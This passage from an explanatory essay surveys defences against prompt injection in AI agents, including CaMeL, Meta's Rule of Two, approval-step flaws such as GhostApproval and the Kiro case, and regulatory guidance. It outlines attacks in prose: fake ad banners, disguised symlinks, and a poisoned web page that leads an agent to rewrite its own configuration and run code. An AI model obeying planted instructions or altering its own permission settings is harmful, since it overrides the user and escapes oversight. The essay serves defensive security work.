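Planning every action in advance is harder still for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write a branch for each thing that might appear. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models have without the protection.

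Those branches also give an attacker more options. Many web pages show a cookie banner, so the plan includes a step to find the banner and click on it. An advertiser can put a fake banner in an ad, and the agent may click on it and end up on the advertiser's site, following its plan as written but acting on false information. Foerster and colleagues tested checks against this, such as comparing the picture on the screen with the page's code, and developed attacks to get around them.

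### The Rule of Two

Few operators will rebuild an agent around an interpreter, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes input that an attacker could have written.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

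Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* reports that if the job requires all three properties, a person should supervise the agent, for example by approving its actions. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is similar, but its last element is sending data out, while Meta's version also covers an agent that deletes files or runs a boiler. Meta's example is an assistant that reads mail from various senders, looks through the owner's inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, so under the rule it could draft a reply but would need the owner's approval to send it.

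Copilot had all three in the EchoLeak case, although its designers might have counted only two, because it couldn't send mail. To apply the rule correctly, they would have had to recognise that displaying an image can be a form of outside communication.

Cline's maintainers could have made a similar mistake. Their agent read strangers' text and could run commands, but the publishing credentials seemed out of its reach until someone considered the cache it shared with the release jobs. If the maintainers had kept that cache out of the release jobs and withheld the key for Anthropic's service, the agent would have had only two properties and could still have read reports and posted replies.

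The rule limits the worst damage, but an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram that labels every pair of properties "Safe", which overstates their safety. In August 2026, Grok read strangers' profiles and posted a false accusation without needing any private data. An agent that reads untrusted text and private files but can't act may still give its user a false summary.

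Memory poisoning can get around the rule, because the rule applies to a single session and a planted note can take effect in a later one. Operators should therefore treat notes saved from outside sources as untrusted input in every later session.

### When approval fails

Meta's rule and CaMeL both fall back on asking a person for approval, which protects the user only if he knows what he is approving and the action waits for his answer. In July 2026, security researchers published an example of each condition failing.

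Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes a flaw in six coding assistants, including Claude Code, Cursor and Amazon Q Developer. The flaw involves symbolic links, which are files that redirect whatever opens them to another file. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* explains that a downloaded project could contain a link disguised as a harmless settings file. The developer would approve an edit to that file, but the assistant would change a sensitive file elsewhere on his computer. In the worst case, the attacker could run his own code on that computer.

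In several of the assistants, the model had identified the real target as dangerous in its reasoning, but the request for approval left this out. A better model would not have fixed that, because the software didn't show the developer information the model had already produced.

According to clinesec's *GhostApproval and the Coding-Agent Supply Chain*, Anthropic at first closed Wiz's report as outside its threat model. Anthropic reasoned that the user was responsible for the outcome because he had confirmed that he trusted the project's folder and had then approved the edit. This position is coherent, since someone who trusts a stranger's project takes a risk with any programming tool, and the tool's developer can't protect people from everything they agree to.

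The argument from approval is weaker than the one from the folder, though, because a person who approves a change to one file has not agreed to change another. Anthropic seems to have recognized some need to inform users, since clinesec notes that the company had already added a warning about symbolic links.

Working with Eran Segal of Kodem Security, Fishbein (2026) found a flaw in Kiro, AWS's coding environment (*When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary*). They hid instructions in a web page. GajShield's *AWS Kiro Flaw Let a Poisoned Web Page Rewrite Its Config* reports that when a developer asked Kiro to summarise the page, Kiro could rewrite its own configuration file and run the attacker's code, and that no approval step could have stopped it. AWS has fixed the flaw.

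The two flaws need different fixes. For GhostApproval, the software should follow the link and show the user the file that will actually change. Checking every request carefully would not have made a developer any safer from the Kiro flaw, so the settings that control what the agent may do should be stored where the agent can't write to them.

CaMeL's interpreter records where each value came from, which could make approval requests more useful. A request could show the employee that the name of the file she is about to send came from notes that other people can edit. Ordinary software would have to write the request, since a misled model might leave something out. Requests would also have to be rare enough for people to read each one, which is a reason to let policies settle routine cases.

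### Can prompt injection be solved?

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an attacker tricks into misusing them. Engineers can repair an ordinary one, but David C doubts that they can fully repair a language model. In December 2025, OpenAI took a similar view when discussing its Atlas browser. It compared prompt injection to online scams and thought it unlikely that anyone would ever completely solve the problem.

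mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) welcomed Meta's description of prompt injection as a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" and complained that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still said it could be fixed. Meta accepts that research may one day make models reliable enough that its rule is no longer needed.

Researchers such as Peters-Gill and Garby offer guarantees about what happens if a model obeys planted text. These don't contradict David C, who is discussing whether it will obey. Planted text can completely fool CaMeL's reader without adding a step to the plan. David C recommends safeguards that don't depend on a language model, and cites CaMeL as one of the first major publications on them. OpenAI gives companies similar advice in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), which starts from the observation that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent is authorised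 to take.

The main disagreement is over how much usefulness to give up. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers whose designs for agents "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". That is acceptable for an assistant with a fixed job, such as sorting bug reports. But a browser agent like Atlas is attractive because people can give it almost any task on almost any site. It also often has to read a page before it can choose its next step. A company that sells such an agent has to rely more on training and monitoring, which reduce successful attacks but don't rule them out.

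They also differ on whether a solution must only stop an outsider from making an agent send money or delete files, or must also protect against false summaries and forged bills. Good designs already come close to the narrower goal in tests, though with considerable drawbacks. No design described here achieves the broader one, and people haven't solved the problem of false summaries and forged bills for themselves either.

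Further results could narrow the disagreement. If CaMeL's drawbacks keep shrinking as models improve, the case for less protected general agents will weaken. If the drawbacks remain about as large as Foerster and colleagues found for agents that use a screen, many companies will probably accept the risk of using less protected agents.

### What authorities ask for

David C advises organisations to follow a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails a company has no right to open its files, so an assistant reading his email shouldn't have that right either. The rule would have stopped EchoLeak and denied Cline's agent access to a shell. It would also stop an assistant from looking up an order to answer a customer's email, unless the operator had separately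 given customers access to their own orders.

He also tells organisations to record what their models read and do, including failed tool calls. An attacker usually needs several tries to get an attack right, so the failures may reveal the attacker before one succeeds. He is sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways. He is also sceptical of any product whose seller claims it stops prompt injection.

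He considers the problem urgent because of what happened with SQL injection. Programmers knew about it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after companies had built databases into websites without protecting them. Better defaults followed a decade of break-ins. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software, and he fears a similar wave of attacks.

National cyber agencies also put containment before efficiency gains in their 2026 joint guidance on agentic AI. The guidance is advisory, so a company that wants the efficiency first can ignore it.

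Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. It mentions data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err, but it doesn't name prompt injection or prescribe a design such as CaMeL. The requirement won't apply until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed it.

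The Act classifies systems used in areas such as hiring and credit as high-risk. A model that scores job applicants would therefore normally have to resist instructions that a candidate hides in their CV. A general office assistant or an agent that sorts bug reports is usually not high-risk, so Article 15 would probably not have applied to Copilot or to Cline's agent.
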